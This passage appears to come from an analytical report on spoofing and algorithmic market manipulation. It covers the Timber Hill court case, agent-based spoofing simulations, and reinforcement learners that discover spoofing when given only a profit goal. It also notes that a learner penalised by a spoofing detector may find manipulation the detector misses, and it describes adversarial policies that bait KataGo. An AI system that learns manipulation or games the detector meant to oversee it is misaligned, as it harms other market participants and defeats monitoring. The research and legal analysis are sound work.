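Real cases give the model some support. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite the Brady Report, an official inquiry into the 1987 stock market crash. Many institutions at the time followed portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling mechanically as prices fell. According to the report, aggressive investors sold in anticipation of further declines, which led the portfolio insurers to sell still more. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management ran into trouble in 1998, Chicago floor traders exploited what they knew of its positions in Treasury bond futures, according to a study by Cai. Neither case tests the model's exact price path. In practice, traders also know less than the model assumes, and a predator who starts selling may run out of money and become prey.

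### Learning the rule and moving first

These schemes depend on knowing how the other side will react, and a trader can sometimes learn this for very little money. In the Timber Hill example, someone who buys ten shares at 101 and sells them back at the new bid of 100 loses ten kroner but learns that even ten shares move the quotes by a full krone. Veiby and Larsen could learn part of this for free by watching other people's trades. Information Age reported that Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper the system was fairly obvious and that "after acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves". The first large purchase also served as a test, because the trade confirmation showed them that they were dealing with Timber Hill. They started the small purchases only after that.

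Traders probe for large buyers and sellers in a similar way. In his Senate testimony, Brigagliano described "liquidity detection", a strategy whose only aim is to find out whether a large buyer or seller is in the market. *The New Market Manipulation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) lists pinging among the common methods of manipulating computerized markets. In pinging, a trader sends out small orders to find large hidden ones.

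Some rules are harder to probe. A stop-loss order reacts only once, and a trader can't test it without triggering it. A predator usually learns of a fund's distress in some other way, perhaps by working for the bank that lent it money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that large hedge funds spread their business over several banks and brokers so that none of them knows too much.

A trader can profit from predicting a reaction only by taking a position before the reaction moves the price. Veiby and Larsen bought their large block while Timber Hill's quotes were still undisturbed. The trader in the stop-loss example sold her borrowed shares before the investors' orders took effect. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's basic model, the predator can sell only at the same time as the distressed trader, but he earns more if she hesitates and he can sell first.

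### Whether exploiting a foolish rule is manipulation

The Oslo District Court convicted both day traders in October 2010. Veiby received a suspended prison sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90 days, and the court confiscated 165,000 kroner from Veiby and 105,000 from Larsen, according to TradeWinds. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders convicted of breaking algo and manipulating prices* reported that Veiby's lawyer accepted that Veiby had worked out how the algorithm would react but denied that this was manipulation. An appeals court acquitted the two men a year later, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in May 2012 by three votes to two.

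Norway's ban on market manipulation is broader than the American definition of spoofing and covers real trades that give misleading signals or produce an artificial price. All five Supreme Court judges agreed that its wording covered the case. The small purchases suggested demand that did not exist, and the resulting price came from the program's automatic response rather than ordinary supply and demand. The wording applied even though the price soon fell back. The judges cited a decision of the EU's Court of Justice about a trader who held a share at an artificial €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares, after which the price settled at €80.15.

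The majority nevertheless acquitted the men under a general reservation in Norwegian criminal law, which exempts conduct that a statute's wording covers but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. A ban this broad needs such a limit because it would also cover an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders, which misleads the market about demand. The judges thought it clear that lawmakers had not wanted to punish that.

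The majority stressed that the two men had traded openly and given no false information, and that expert witnesses and other market participants regarded the method as generally acceptable. The method had also removed an inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in this way. The men were small traders who could do little harm to the market. They usually bought less than the full quantity on offer, so the experts thought other traders had not taken the purchases as a sign that the share was underpriced. The majority added that a firm may sensibly accept some losses to clever counterparties if a better program would cost more, and it hesitated to make other investors criminally liable for adapting to that choice. Judge Webster, who wrote the opinion, said she had reached her conclusion with doubt.

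Judge Tønder based his dissent on the difference between a program and a foolish human trader. He reasoned that a person who priced shares this way would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program could not notice, so the men could repeat the trick for months, each time creating a false price for everyone in the market. He did not accept that they had done the market a service, since they could have reported the flaw to the regulator but instead used it until the exchange caught them. He also doubted that Timber Hill was the only one affected. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR, a Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

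Tønder's argument about programs is hard to dismiss. The majority treated Timber Hill's losses as the result of a business decision, but a firm can only decide to accept a flaw it knows about. However, the losses led Timber Hill to change the program, and a rule that protected every badly designed algorithm would give firms less reason to design good ones.

Tor Henning Rustan Knudsen, the state prosecutor who lost the case, asked afterwards whether people were free to manipulate the market whenever their counterparty was a robot. In *Robotsaken*, Knudsen (2012) stressed that the answer depends on the facts of each case, and that the majority had been in doubt. The acquittal relied heavily on how little the trades affected anyone besides Timber Hill. Momentum ignition would probably be harder to defend under the same reasoning, because it succeeds only when other traders take the price move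 as a signal.

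## What agent-based models of spoofing find

An agent-based model simulates a market with many separate trading programs, each following its own rule, and the price results from their trades. Researchers can run the same simulated day twice, once with a spoofer and once without, and any difference must come from the false orders. Nobody can rerun the real afternoon of May 6, 2010 without Navinder Sarao's orders, so his share in the crash remains uncertain. In an agent-based model, the reaction to an imbalanced order book depends on how many traders read the book and what they have learned from it, whereas the mathematical models of Cartea, Tao and their co-authors assume a fixed reaction.

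The main agent-based model of spoofing comes from *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* by Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), which extends a 2017 paper of the same title by Wang and Wellman.

### The simulated market and its traders

The traders buy and sell one security in a limit order book. Its underlying value averages 100,000 ticks, and each run lasts 10,000 steps. At every step, the value moves 5 percent of the way back to its average and receives a random shock u:

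r(t) = 0.05 × 100,000 + 0.95 × r(t − 1) + u(t).

Each trader comes to the market about once every 200 steps. It receives an imprecise reading of the security's current value, cancels its old order and places a new one for a single unit. It is randomly assigned to buy or sell. Traders also have private reasons to hold more or less of the security, such as an investment target, and these differences make trading worthwhile. A trader's surplus is its cash at the end of the run plus the value it places on its holdings at that point.

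Zero-intelligence traders price each order at a random margin from their own valuation. A trader that values a unit at 100,300 and draws a margin of 200 bids 100,100. Some versions immediately accept the best ask if it gives them enough of that margin, but none uses the order book's depth or history.

Belief-learning traders estimate how likely the market is to accept each price. They remember the orders from the last few trades, between two and eight of them depending on the version. For a bid at price P, the estimate is

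f(P) = (TB + A) / (TB + A + RB).

TB is the number of remembered bids at P or lower that traded, A is the number of offers to sell at P or lower, and RB is the number of bids at P or higher that failed. A bid at P would probably have succeeded where a lower bid did and failed where a higher bid did. An order that has waited more than 200 steps counts as a failure, and a shorter wait counts as a fraction of one. A buyer who values a unit at v then chooses the price P that maximizes (v − P) × f(P), where v − P is the gain from a trade and f(P) is the estimated chance of getting one. Sellers use the mirror image of this rule.

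The spoofer enters at step 1,000 with a bid for 200 units and keeps it one tick below the best bid as the best bid changes. The order book normally holds about 12 units on each side in a market with 28 traders and about 30 in a market with 65. The false bid therefore raises the imbalance of a balanced book from zero to 0.89 in the smaller market and 0.77 in the larger one.

*The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, uses the same kinds of traders and explains why the spoofer's bid works. Belief learners treat the bid's unfilled units as failed attempts to buy. In an invented example, a buyer values a unit at 110 and is choosing between bidding 100 and 104. The best bid is 101, so the spoofer bids for 200 units just below it, at 100. Those 200 units have waited 100 steps, so they count as 100 failures.

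| Buyer's bid | Chance of a trade before the false bid | Expected gain | Chance of a trade after it | Expected gain |
|---:|:---|---:|:---|---:|
| 100 | 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60 | 6.0 | 6 / (6 + 4 + 100) = 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 104 | 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90 | 5.4 | 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90 | 5.4 |

The buyer bids 100 before the spoof and 104 after it, because the false bid at 100 lowers the buyer's estimate only for prices up to 100. A false bid for 20 units would have had the same result, since it would have reduced the expected gain at 100 to 3. The spoof does not directly change sellers' estimates for prices above 100, so their asks rise only once the higher real bids arrive.

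The false bid changes the buyer's estimate of the price it must offer, but not its estimate of the security's value. Real traders may also take a large bid as a sign that someone knows good news, so the model leaves out one way spoofing could work.

### Letting traders choose their rules

If the researchers simply decided that every trader was a belief learner, they would almost guarantee that spoofing works. They instead let the traders choose among eleven strategies, seven of them zero-intelligence and four belief-learning, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no trader can gain by switching alone. Because the payoffs come from simulations, the method goes by the name of empirical game-theoretic analysis. It has four steps:

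1. Assign a strategy to every trader, run the market thousands of times and average what each strategy earns.
2. Repeat this for other combinations of strategies and collect the results in a payoff table.
3. Look for an equilibrium within a small set of strategies.
4. Test whether a trader could earn more with a strategy outside that set. If so, add the strategy and search again.

An equilibrium is usually a mixture, for example one in which each trader has an 88 percent chance of being a belief learner.

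Twenty-eight traders choosing among eleven strategies can produce more than 472 million combinations. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate the market with a four-player game, which has only 1,001. To estimate one trader's payoff from a strategy, they treat that trader individually and divide the other 27 into three groups of nine, each sharing one strategy. The approximation works if payoffs change smoothly as more traders adopt a strategy.

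The researchers repeat the search in nine environments, one for each combination of three shock sizes and three error levels. A typical shock to the security's value is 316, 707 or 1,000 ticks, and a typical error in a trader's reading of that value is 32, 1,000 or about 31,600 ticks. At the highest error level, a trader learns almost nothing about the value from its own reading.

Without a spoofer, traders choose belief learning in most environments. The exceptions are two markets with 28 traders, large shocks and small or medium reading errors, where everyone chooses zero intelligence. Belief learning is most popular when there are many traders, prices are stable enough for the past to be informative, and a trader's own readings are poor.

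Reading the order book also benefits the whole market. With 28 traders, small shocks and accurate readings, the best possible total surplus averages 18,389. The traders achieve about 99 percent of it when they can use belief learning and 92 percent when they cannot.

### The price rise and who pays for it

The researchers then add the spoofer while keeping every trader's strategy fixed. They simulate 20,000 pairs of runs for each equilibrium. In both runs of a pair, the traders arrive at the same moments and receive the same information, so only the false bid differs.

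Prices rise in every environment that has belief learners, and they rise more with 28 traders than with 65. The rise is small. In the 2017 version of the model, Wang and Wellman plot it for 28 traders on a scale that ends at 40 ticks, or 0.04 percent of the average value. All traders know that average and know that shocks fade quickly (half of any shock disappears within about 14 steps), which probably helps to keep the price near the average. Traders in most real markets don't have such a reliable guide to value.

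When belief learners outnumber zero-intelligence traders, the price tends to keep drifting up, because each belief learner takes the previous one's higher bid as evidence. Zero-intelligence traders price their orders as before, so the price partly corrects when there are many of them. The price rise generally levels off or shrinks toward the end of a run.

The false bid shifts surplus between the two kinds of trader and destroys some of it:

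| Traders | Belief learners' total surplus | Zero-intelligence traders' total surplus | Net change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 | −184 | +19 | −165 |
| 65 | −238 | +40 | −198 |

Zero-intelligence traders gain because they can sell to belief learners who now bid too much. The spoofer gains nothing because it never trades in these runs. About 90 percent of what belief learners lose in the smaller market, and 83 percent in the larger one, is surplus that no trader gains, because misleading prices keep some units from reaching the traders who value them most. This net loss is about 0.9 percent of the total surplus with 28 traders and 0.5 percent with 65.

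In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues let the spoofer trade for profit. It buys one unit below the average value, keeps up a false bid for 1,000 steps and then sells the unit above the average value. With 28 traders, it earns 206.1 ticks on average, compared with 201.8 if it waits 1,000 steps without spoofing. With 65 traders, it earns 50.5 with spoofing and 46.3 without. Spoofing adds about four ticks in both cases, and most of the profit comes from buying low and selling high in a market that always returns to its average.

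The increase is statistically significant in every environment, but it would not cover much of a fine, which the model does not include. It also looks small compared with the losses of the other 28 traders, which in the fixed-strategy runs are about 165 ticks over 9,000 steps of spoofing, or roughly 18 ticks per 1,000 steps. The exact ratio means little, because a spoofer with more units to sell would earn more than four ticks.

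### Why traders keep reading the book

A spoofer gives traders a reason to stop learning from the order book, so Wang and colleagues repeat their search for equilibria with the spoofer present. The table gives the results for 65 traders, with a range where the search found more than one equilibrium.

| Shocks | Reading errors | Belief learners, no spoofer | Belief learners, spoofer | Total surplus, no spoofer | Total surplus, spoofer |
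|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | Small | 71–95% | 70% | 43,010–43,157 | 42,868–42,993 |
| Small | Medium | 79–83% | 80% | 43,086–43,249 | 42,961 |
| Small | Large | 94% | 74–80% | 42,946 | 43,061–43,103 |
| Medium | Small | 57% | 41–50% | 42,804 | 42,639–42,698 |
| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% | 42,745–42,807 | 42,624 |
| Medium | Large | 86% | 75–76% | 43,265 | 43,038–43,101 |
| Large | Small | 37% | 0–29% | 42,455 | 39,502–41,815 |
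| Large | Medium | 32–37% | 0% | 42,144–42,383 | 40,091 |
| Large | Large | 89% | 71% | 42,981 | 43,143 |

Belief learning becomes less common in most environments, but traders still use it in eight of the nine. In the market with 28 traders, it appears in seven environments without a spoofer and in six with one. The spoofer can therefore keep exploiting these markets even though every trader could have switched to a strategy that ignores false bids.

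Traders keep using belief learning because the order book remains informative. A false bid makes them overpay a little, but the real orders still help them find good prices. In the market with 28 traders, small shocks and accurate readings, the traders achieve 98 percent of the best possible surplus even with the spoofer present, compared with 92 percent if nobody learned from the book. As belief learners become rarer, the false bid also moves the price less, so those who remain have less reason to give up belief learning. Spoofing survives in Williams and Skrzypacz's model for the related reason that false and honest orders look alike.

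The largest losses in the table occur where traders stop learning from the order book. With large shocks and medium reading errors, total surplus drops by about 5 percent after the spoofer arrives. No belief learners remain in that equilibrium, so the false bid no longer fools anyone, but surplus still falls because traders don't use the information in honest orders either.

In two environments with 65 traders and large reading errors, total surplus is slightly higher with the spoofer than without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise and spoofing together push traders toward zero-intelligence strategies that earn more there.

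These equilibria hold only for the eleven strategies available, and the researchers call them provisional because a new strategy could overturn them. In the same study, hiding part of the order book or changing the learning rule can make belief learners harder to exploit. The spoofer in this part of the study always spoofs, without considering whether it is worthwhile.

### Deep and thin markets

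Tao and colleagues could not settle whether deep or thin markets are easier to spoof. Gu and colleagues address this question by adding a market maker to the simulation, which places about eight orders on each side of the book. In the deepest market, its nearest bid and ask are 16 ticks apart, and its further orders are spaced 10 ticks apart. In the thinnest, the gap between the nearest bid and ask is 256 ticks, and the spacing is 100. The market also includes twelve zero-intelligence traders, twelve belief learners and one spoofer.

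The spoofer again shows a false bid for 200 units, but it now also offers one unit for sale each time it comes to the market. It has to decide how much to ask. In one version it always asks one tick more than the security's estimated final value. A "tuned" version uses the price that earned most in a trial of different prices, and a third version learns its price by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The tuned spoofer's best prices, in ticks above the estimated value, were:

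| Gap between the market maker's nearest bid and ask | Further orders every 10 ticks | Every 50 ticks | Every 100 ticks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 64 | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 256 | 100 | 110 | 140 |

In deep markets, the tuned spoofer does best by selling often for a small profit. In thin markets, it asks for much more and sells less often, and both its profit and the belief learners' losses are greater. Gu and colleagues describe these as two separate regimes and suspect that spoofers switch between them at some critical depth. The tuned spoofer sold about 1.5 units more per run in the three deepest markets than in the others, but the best prices rise fairly steadily from 10 to 140, so a gradual change would fit the nine markets about as well as a sudden one.

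The market maker weakens the spoofer in two ways. Its offers to sell increase A, the number of low-priced offers in the belief learners' formula. This offsets some of the apparent failures that the false bid adds. In the invented example above, 100 offers at or below 100 would raise the estimate for a bid of 100 from 0.05 back to 0.50. The market maker also competes for the buyers whom the false bid attracts, and its offers often trade first because they are cheaper than the spoofer's.

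Some versions of the spoofer hurt the belief learners, but the one that asks only a tick above the estimated value sells so cheaply that the belief learners come out ahead in most of the markets. Zero-intelligence traders gain from every version of the spoofer in all nine markets.

The profits in this study include what the spoofer would have earned just by offering units above their value and waiting. In Wang and colleagues' smaller market, that strategy accounted for 98 percent of the profit. Prices therefore provide stronger evidence than profits that depth protects a market. The tuned spoofer barely moved prices in the deepest market but raised them substantially in the thinnest. Gu and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation by Martínez-Miranda and co-authors, who concluded that depth helps a spoofer because trades happen faster, but did not examine how depth affects the rest of the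 market.

### Speed and the risk of a fill

Wang and colleagues assume that the spoofer reacts infinitely fast. Their other traders buy or sell one unit at a time, so each seller trades with the best bid. The spoofer moves its own, lower bid before the next trader arrives, so the false bid can never trade. This is nearly true of a fast real spoofer such as Michael Coscia, whose large orders almost never traded.

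In the study by Gu and colleagues, the spoofer's false bids can trade while it is away from the market. A fast spoofer returns every 50 steps on average and a slow one about every 167, but some other trader arrives roughly every 20 steps, so even the fast spoofer is exposed. More of the slow spoofer's false bids traded, especially in thin markets. The fast spoofer earned 34.5 percent more than the slow one in the deepest market and 12.6 percent more in the thinnest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Tackle Spoofing Through Market Design* (2024) describes a separate agent-based study in which randomly delaying the execution of market orders made spoofing less attractive.

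Both models probably still understate the danger to the spoofer, because their traders sell one unit at a time, so an unlucky spoofer has to buy only one. In a real market, one large seller could fill the whole false bid, and the loss could cancel out the gains from many successful rounds.

### Price responses in real order books

The rules written for simulated traders determine how strongly they react to the order book, so the size of the reaction needs to be checked against real prices. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used Nasdaq data for five stocks on June 21, 2012. For each second of the day, apart from the first and last ten minutes, they calculated the imbalance over the best three price levels and compared it with the price change over the next second, measured in half-spreads (half the gap between the best bid and the best ask).

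A one-unit rise in the imbalance, for example from evenly balanced to only buyers, was associated with a price rise of 0.35 half-spreads for Intel, 0.48 for Microsoft, and at most 0.03 for Apple, Amazon and Google. Cartea and colleagues' data from 2017 show a similar contrast between Intel and both Amazon and Google.

The contrast depends partly on the unit of measurement. Intel and Microsoft usually had a spread of one cent, while the other three stocks had spreads of several cents. Measured in cents, all five responses lie between 0.13 and 0.24. A spoofer who wants a better price on a fixed number of shares cares about the price change in cents, so the stocks with wide spreads may be less resistant than the first comparison suggests.

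Even for Intel, the response is modest. If the imbalance rises from zero to 0.5, the expected price change is 0.17 half-spreads (less than a tenth of a cent) after one second and about half a cent after ten. Buying at the ask and selling at the bid costs a full cent, so displaying enough orders to create that imbalance would get a trader a better price on a purchase or sale she already wanted to make, but would not cover that cent if she bought and resold.

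These figures cover one day and show only that imbalance predicts price changes. Most of the orders behind them were presumably genuine. A false order might move the price less because it lacks the real demand that usually follows a large bid.

Nandi and colleagues tested the effect of a display directly in ABIDES, a market simulator that other researchers had built. In its standard market, 1,116 programs trade with each other, and prices change only through what they do. Every 60 seconds, a test program displayed orders on one side of the book, recorded the price over the next few seconds and then cancelled the orders. The researchers compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the display. The table gives the size of the display as a multiple of the usual depth at the best price.

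| Size of display | Ticks behind the best price | Change in imbalance | Price move after 1 second (half-spreads) | After 5 seconds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Displays next to the best price moved that price in the expected direction, and for the smaller displays the effect after one second was close to that predicted from the Intel and Microsoft data. But a display six times the usual depth had little more effect than one equal to the usual depth. The belief learners' formula also has this limit, because once the false bid has made a low price seem to have no chance of trading, adding units to the bid changes nothing. A model in which the price moves in proportion to the imbalance therefore overstates the effect of very large spoof orders.

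The cause of the movement is less clear. In each round, other programs traded against five to nine lots of the nearby displays, and a false bid that absorbs sales keeps the price from falling even if no program treats it as information. The display five ticks away traded less than one lot per round, so it is a better test of whether programs react to orders they see but don't trade with. It had almost no effect after one second and a modest effect after five. This result is weaker support for Wang and colleagues' mechanism, in which the false bid never trades and affects the price only by changing traders' beliefs.

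The ABIDES simulations also don't clearly support the finding that thin markets are easier to spoof. When the researchers cut the number of programs that trade on the security's value from 102 to 20, the nearby displays moved the price by 0.34 to 0.40 half-spreads after five seconds, somewhat less than with 102. But a half-spread may be wider in a thinner market, so the price could still have moved more in cents.

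### From trading programs to other automated systems

The finding most likely to apply outside markets is that an exploitable rule can survive even when its users know that somebody exploits it. Suppose real signals arrive r times a year and each response to one is worth g. False signals arrive q times, and each response to one costs l. A defender who cannot tell them apart does better to keep responding as long as

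r × g > q × l.

Belief learners are in a similar position, because they gain more from honest orders than they lose to the false bid. This comparison does not depend on prices or order books, and it would also explain why an air defense crew that knows about decoys might leave its automatic mode on.

The numbers from these market simulations do not carry over to missile defense. A belief learner that overpays loses a few ticks and gets another chance about 200 steps later, and researchers can average its results over 20,000 runs. A missile battery may fire at the wrong aircraft only once, but the damage from that launch could outweigh years of correct decisions, so an average over many runs is a poor guide to whether it should fire.

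Equilibrium is also a doubtful assumption for armed forces. It requires the players to know or learn by experience how well each rule performs against the others. Trading firms get that information every day, but armed forces have seldom used their automatic modes in combat, so they may keep a bad rule for years or abandon a good one after a single mistake.

The simulated traders cannot retaliate, and the spoofer wants only a better price from them. The closest counterpart to escalation in these models is the upward drift in markets dominated by belief learners, where each trader takes the previous trader's mistake as evidence. Zero-intelligence traders dampened that drift because they reacted to different information. By analogy, a network of air defenses that all use the same rule might amplify a false signal that a more varied network would correct. To test this, researchers would need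 to simulate the defenses' actual response rules, which armed forces have good reason to keep secret.

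## When algorithms learn to exploit each other without being told to

In the simulations described so far, the spoofers follow a plan that a researcher wrote. Even the version of Gu and colleagues' spoofer that learns its own asking price has the false bid built in. But a trading algorithm can also learn to manipulate the market on its own when its designer gave it only the goal of making a profit.

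### A market maker that learns to tilt the book

García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, gives the latest version of a model that he developed with Álvaro Cartea and Patrick Chang. A market maker hands her decisions to a learning algorithm. At each step, perhaps every half second, the algorithm observes how many units she holds and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It then chooses one of seven actions:

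- bid for one unit at the best bid, or offer one at the best ask;
- display a large bid or a large offer, and withdraw it before the next step;
- buy or sell one unit immediately with a market order;
- do nothing.

The reward for each step is

change in wealth − αq²,

where q is the number of units she holds afterwards and α measures how much she dislikes holding them. A bid or offer that trades earns half the spread between best bid and best ask, while a market order costs half the spread. The algorithm looks for the rule that brings the highest total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones.

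The manipulation takes a sequence of actions. A market maker with units to sell displays a large bid and then, once the book is buy-heavy, offers a unit for sale. None of the seven actions available to it is manipulative by itself.

Trading in Amazon shares in April 2023 shows why this sequence can be profitable. In a sell-heavy book, an offer to sell had a 4.5 percent chance of trading within half a second, and a bid had an 8.6 percent chance. In a buy-heavy book, the offer's chance rose to 9.3 percent. The table applies these figures to a market maker who holds one unit in a sell-heavy book. It assumes that a large bid always makes the book buy-heavy for the next step, that at most one unit of the bid trades, and that the book otherwise stays sell-heavy.

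| First half-second | Second half-second | Expected trades | Expected income (cents) | Expected sum of q² |
|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offer one unit | Offer it again if unsold | 0.088 | 0.053 | 1.87 |
| Bid for one unit | Offer one unit | 0.131 | 0.079 | 2.46 |
| Display a large bid | Offer one unit | 0.180 | 0.108 | 2.41 |

The large bid earns about twice as much as honest selling, but it sometimes leaves her with two units instead of one. It is the better choice if α is below (0.108 − 0.053) / (2.41 − 1.87), or about 0.1 cents. The full model covers more than two steps, so its thresholds differ, but the trade-off is the same. The algorithm manipulates more often if the market maker tolerates more inventory risk, and sells at once with a market order if she is very averse to it. Manipulation also stops being profitable as the spread shrinks toward zero.

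García Arenas proves that some values of α lead to manipulation if the book meets certain conditions. The main two are that offers trade more readily than bids when the book is buy-heavy, and that the reverse holds when it is sell-heavy. He checked six Nasdaq stocks (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla) at intervals of five seconds, one second and half a second, and both conditions held every time. In the 2017 data, Amazon's buyers had arrived more often when its book was sell-heavy, but by April 2023, when its average spread was only 1.2 cents, they arrived almost seven times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a sell-heavy one.

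The result also depends on a large order tilting the book. For most of the stocks, the order could fail to do so 20 to 50 percent of the time and the result would still hold. For Cisco and Intel, the limit was between 4 and 20 percent, depending on the interval. At the reported average queue sizes, turning the book buy-heavy takes about 600 extra shares for Amazon and 3,700 for Intel.

These data show an opportunity in the market, but they don't show that a live algorithm has taken it. García Arenas estimated the chances of a trade by following imaginary one-unit orders through the historical record. The tilts in that record arose mostly from real supply and demand, and the model assumes that a false tilt has the same effect. It also assumes that the tilt outlasts the large order because other traders have added orders on the same side. The ABIDES tests gave only weak evidence that traders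 react this way to orders that never trade.

In another simulation, two algorithms trade in the same book. With Amazon's figures, half-second steps and no initial inventory, the less risk-averse one produces 14.5 manipulative sequences in 50 steps when it trades alone. When the two train separately and then trade against each other, it produces 32.8, because each can profit from a tilt the other created. But if both start with four units to sell and continue learning together, the same algorithm manipulates less than it would alone.

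### A simulated trader that discovered spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a learning agent into ABIDES, a market simulator he had helped build. The agent traded alongside 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders that compare the price with their own estimate of the share's worth, and 10 fast traders that predict prices from the order book's imbalance.

Byrd first added a hand-written spoofer, which bought shares and then used false bids to sell them at a higher price. Over 1,160 simulated days, the imbalance traders lost money to it. Their losses grew with the size of the false orders, up to a limit. The distance between the false bids and the best price made no difference within the range he tried.

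He then replaced the spoofer with an algorithm that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every attempt. The algorithm could buy immediately, place bids below the market, renew or cancel them, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. After ten days of training, it was making money in much the same way as the hand-written spoofer. The table gives average daily profits in dollars for four sizes of bid.

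| Shares bid for | Learner | Fastest imbalance trader | Each other imbalance trader | Each value trader | Each zero-intelligence trader |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 750 | 23,644 | 63,851 | −118,565 | 466 | 1,493 |
| 1,000 | 100,450 | 20,455 | −293,520 | 1,223 | 3,818 |
| 1,500 | 120,997 | −101,012 | −546,697 | 2,068 | 7,732 |
| 2,500 | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

These gains and losses cancel out almost exactly when multiplied by the number of traders of each kind. With bids for 1,500 shares, the ten imbalance traders together lose about $5 million a day. The learner keeps only 2.4 percent of that, and the rest goes to the thousand traders who ignore the book. With bids for 2,500 shares, the learner's profit is about half as large, yet the imbalance traders lose 40 percent more, so its profit is a poor measure of the damage it does.

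Byrd suggests that the other traders gain because spoofing stops the imbalance traders from exploiting them. His runs without spoofing don't fit this explanation well. In those runs, nine of the ten imbalance traders already lose about $1,800 a day each, and the zero-intelligence traders make a small profit. More likely, traders who ignore the order book gain by selling at inflated prices to those who read it, as in Wang and colleagues' simulations.

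Byrd's evidence that the learner was spoofing comes from a neural network he trained on the hand-written spoofer's orders. It gives a trader's last 20 actions a score Θ between 0 and 1. A fixed spoofing strategy scored 0.84 on average, a fixed honest one scored 0, and the learner scored 0.76. A version of the learner that could not place or cancel waiting bids also scored 0 but earned only about $400 a day.

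Gu and colleagues mention a related result by Shearer and co-authors, in which learning algorithms whose only goal was profit found ways to manipulate a financial benchmark, a reference price that other contracts use.

### Teaching the learner not to spoof

Byrd used the same detector to discourage spoofing in two ways. In reward shaping, he multiplied the reward for a profitable trade by 1 − Θ, so a profit from an obvious spoof earned almost no reward. In action reranking, the program added each possible next action to the recent history, calculated the resulting score, and made actions with high scores less likely.

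| Learner | Average detector score | Learner's daily profit | Daily loss of each slower imbalance trader |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| No cancellable bids | 0.00 | $405 | $1,776 |
| No guidance | 0.76 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Reward shaping | 0.07 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Action reranking | 0.04 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Both methods removed most of the behavior that the detector recognizes. They also eliminated the unguided learner's rare but enormous losses, which probably occurred when its false bids were filled. Byrd concludes that the guided learners stay profitable without spoofing.

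That conclusion may be too generous. The guided learners still cost the slower imbalance traders almost 50 times as much as the learner without cancellable bids did. The low scores are weak evidence of honest trading, since each learner had trained to keep that score low. A learner may have found another way to mislead the imbalance traders that the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that his methods can only inhibit behavior the detector recognizes, but he did not test separately for other kinds of manipulation.

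### Who intended it

In their working paper, Cartea and colleagues call the spoofing in their model unintentional because the market maker never gives the algorithm a manipulative action. They add that spoofing is still "the best course of action", so the algorithm is maximizing its reward rather than malfunctioning.

This makes a law based on intent hard to apply. Michael Coscia's programmer could testify about what Coscia had asked for, but a learner's designer may truthfully say she asked only for profit with limited inventory. Byrd cites CFTC guidance that reckless trading does not count as spoofing, so he thinks an accidental spoof by a learner may not violate the US ban. EU rules put more of the burden on firms beforehand by requiring them to test their algorithms for unintended behavior.

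García Arenas proposes a substitute for intent that an investigator could calculate. The test compares the algorithm's expected future reward if the large order trades with its expected reward if it doesn't. The order is a spoof if trading would lower the expected reward. If trading would raise it, the large bid is a way to buy a unit and resell it quickly while the order book is tilted. He calls this manipulation for a round-trip trade, and it mostly falls outside the American definition of spoofing because the strategy doesn't depend on the order going unfilled.

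In his Amazon and Cisco examples, whether a large bid counts as a spoof depends on α. As the market maker becomes more tolerant of risk, the same bid changes from a spoof into the first half of a round trip. A legal test whose result depends on a risk setting is awkward, but it at least replaces a guess about a state of mind with a number. Investigators would need access to the algorithm's internal estimates to apply the test.

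The test also leaves out what the firm knew. A firm that finds the pattern in its trading records and leaves the algorithm running has adopted manipulation as a strategy, even if nobody planned the first spoof and the same algorithm is still placing the same kinds of orders.

### Adversarial policies in games

The market maker's algorithm learns to manipulate a crowd of traders. In games, researchers have trained algorithms to exploit a single opponent. They call the result an adversarial policy, a policy being the rule that selects a player's next move. Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with simulated robots. They trained an attacker against a fixed opponent, and it won by falling into odd positions that made the opponent stumble, rather than by playing well.

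Later attacks worked against Go programs that play better than any human. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that adversarial policies won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo, the leading Go program, by tricking it into serious blunders. Amateurs easily beat the same policies. A program's strength against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor guide to how easily somebody can bait it.

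The researchers wanted these attackers to beat KataGo but did not tell them how, which places this case between an accidental exploit and one planned in advance. The attackers could learn because KataGo's policy stayed the same from one training game to the next, just as Timber Hill's pricing rule stayed the same while the two Norwegian day traders tested it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* also describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a policy fails and does not need to train an attacker, so finding such weaknesses may become easier.

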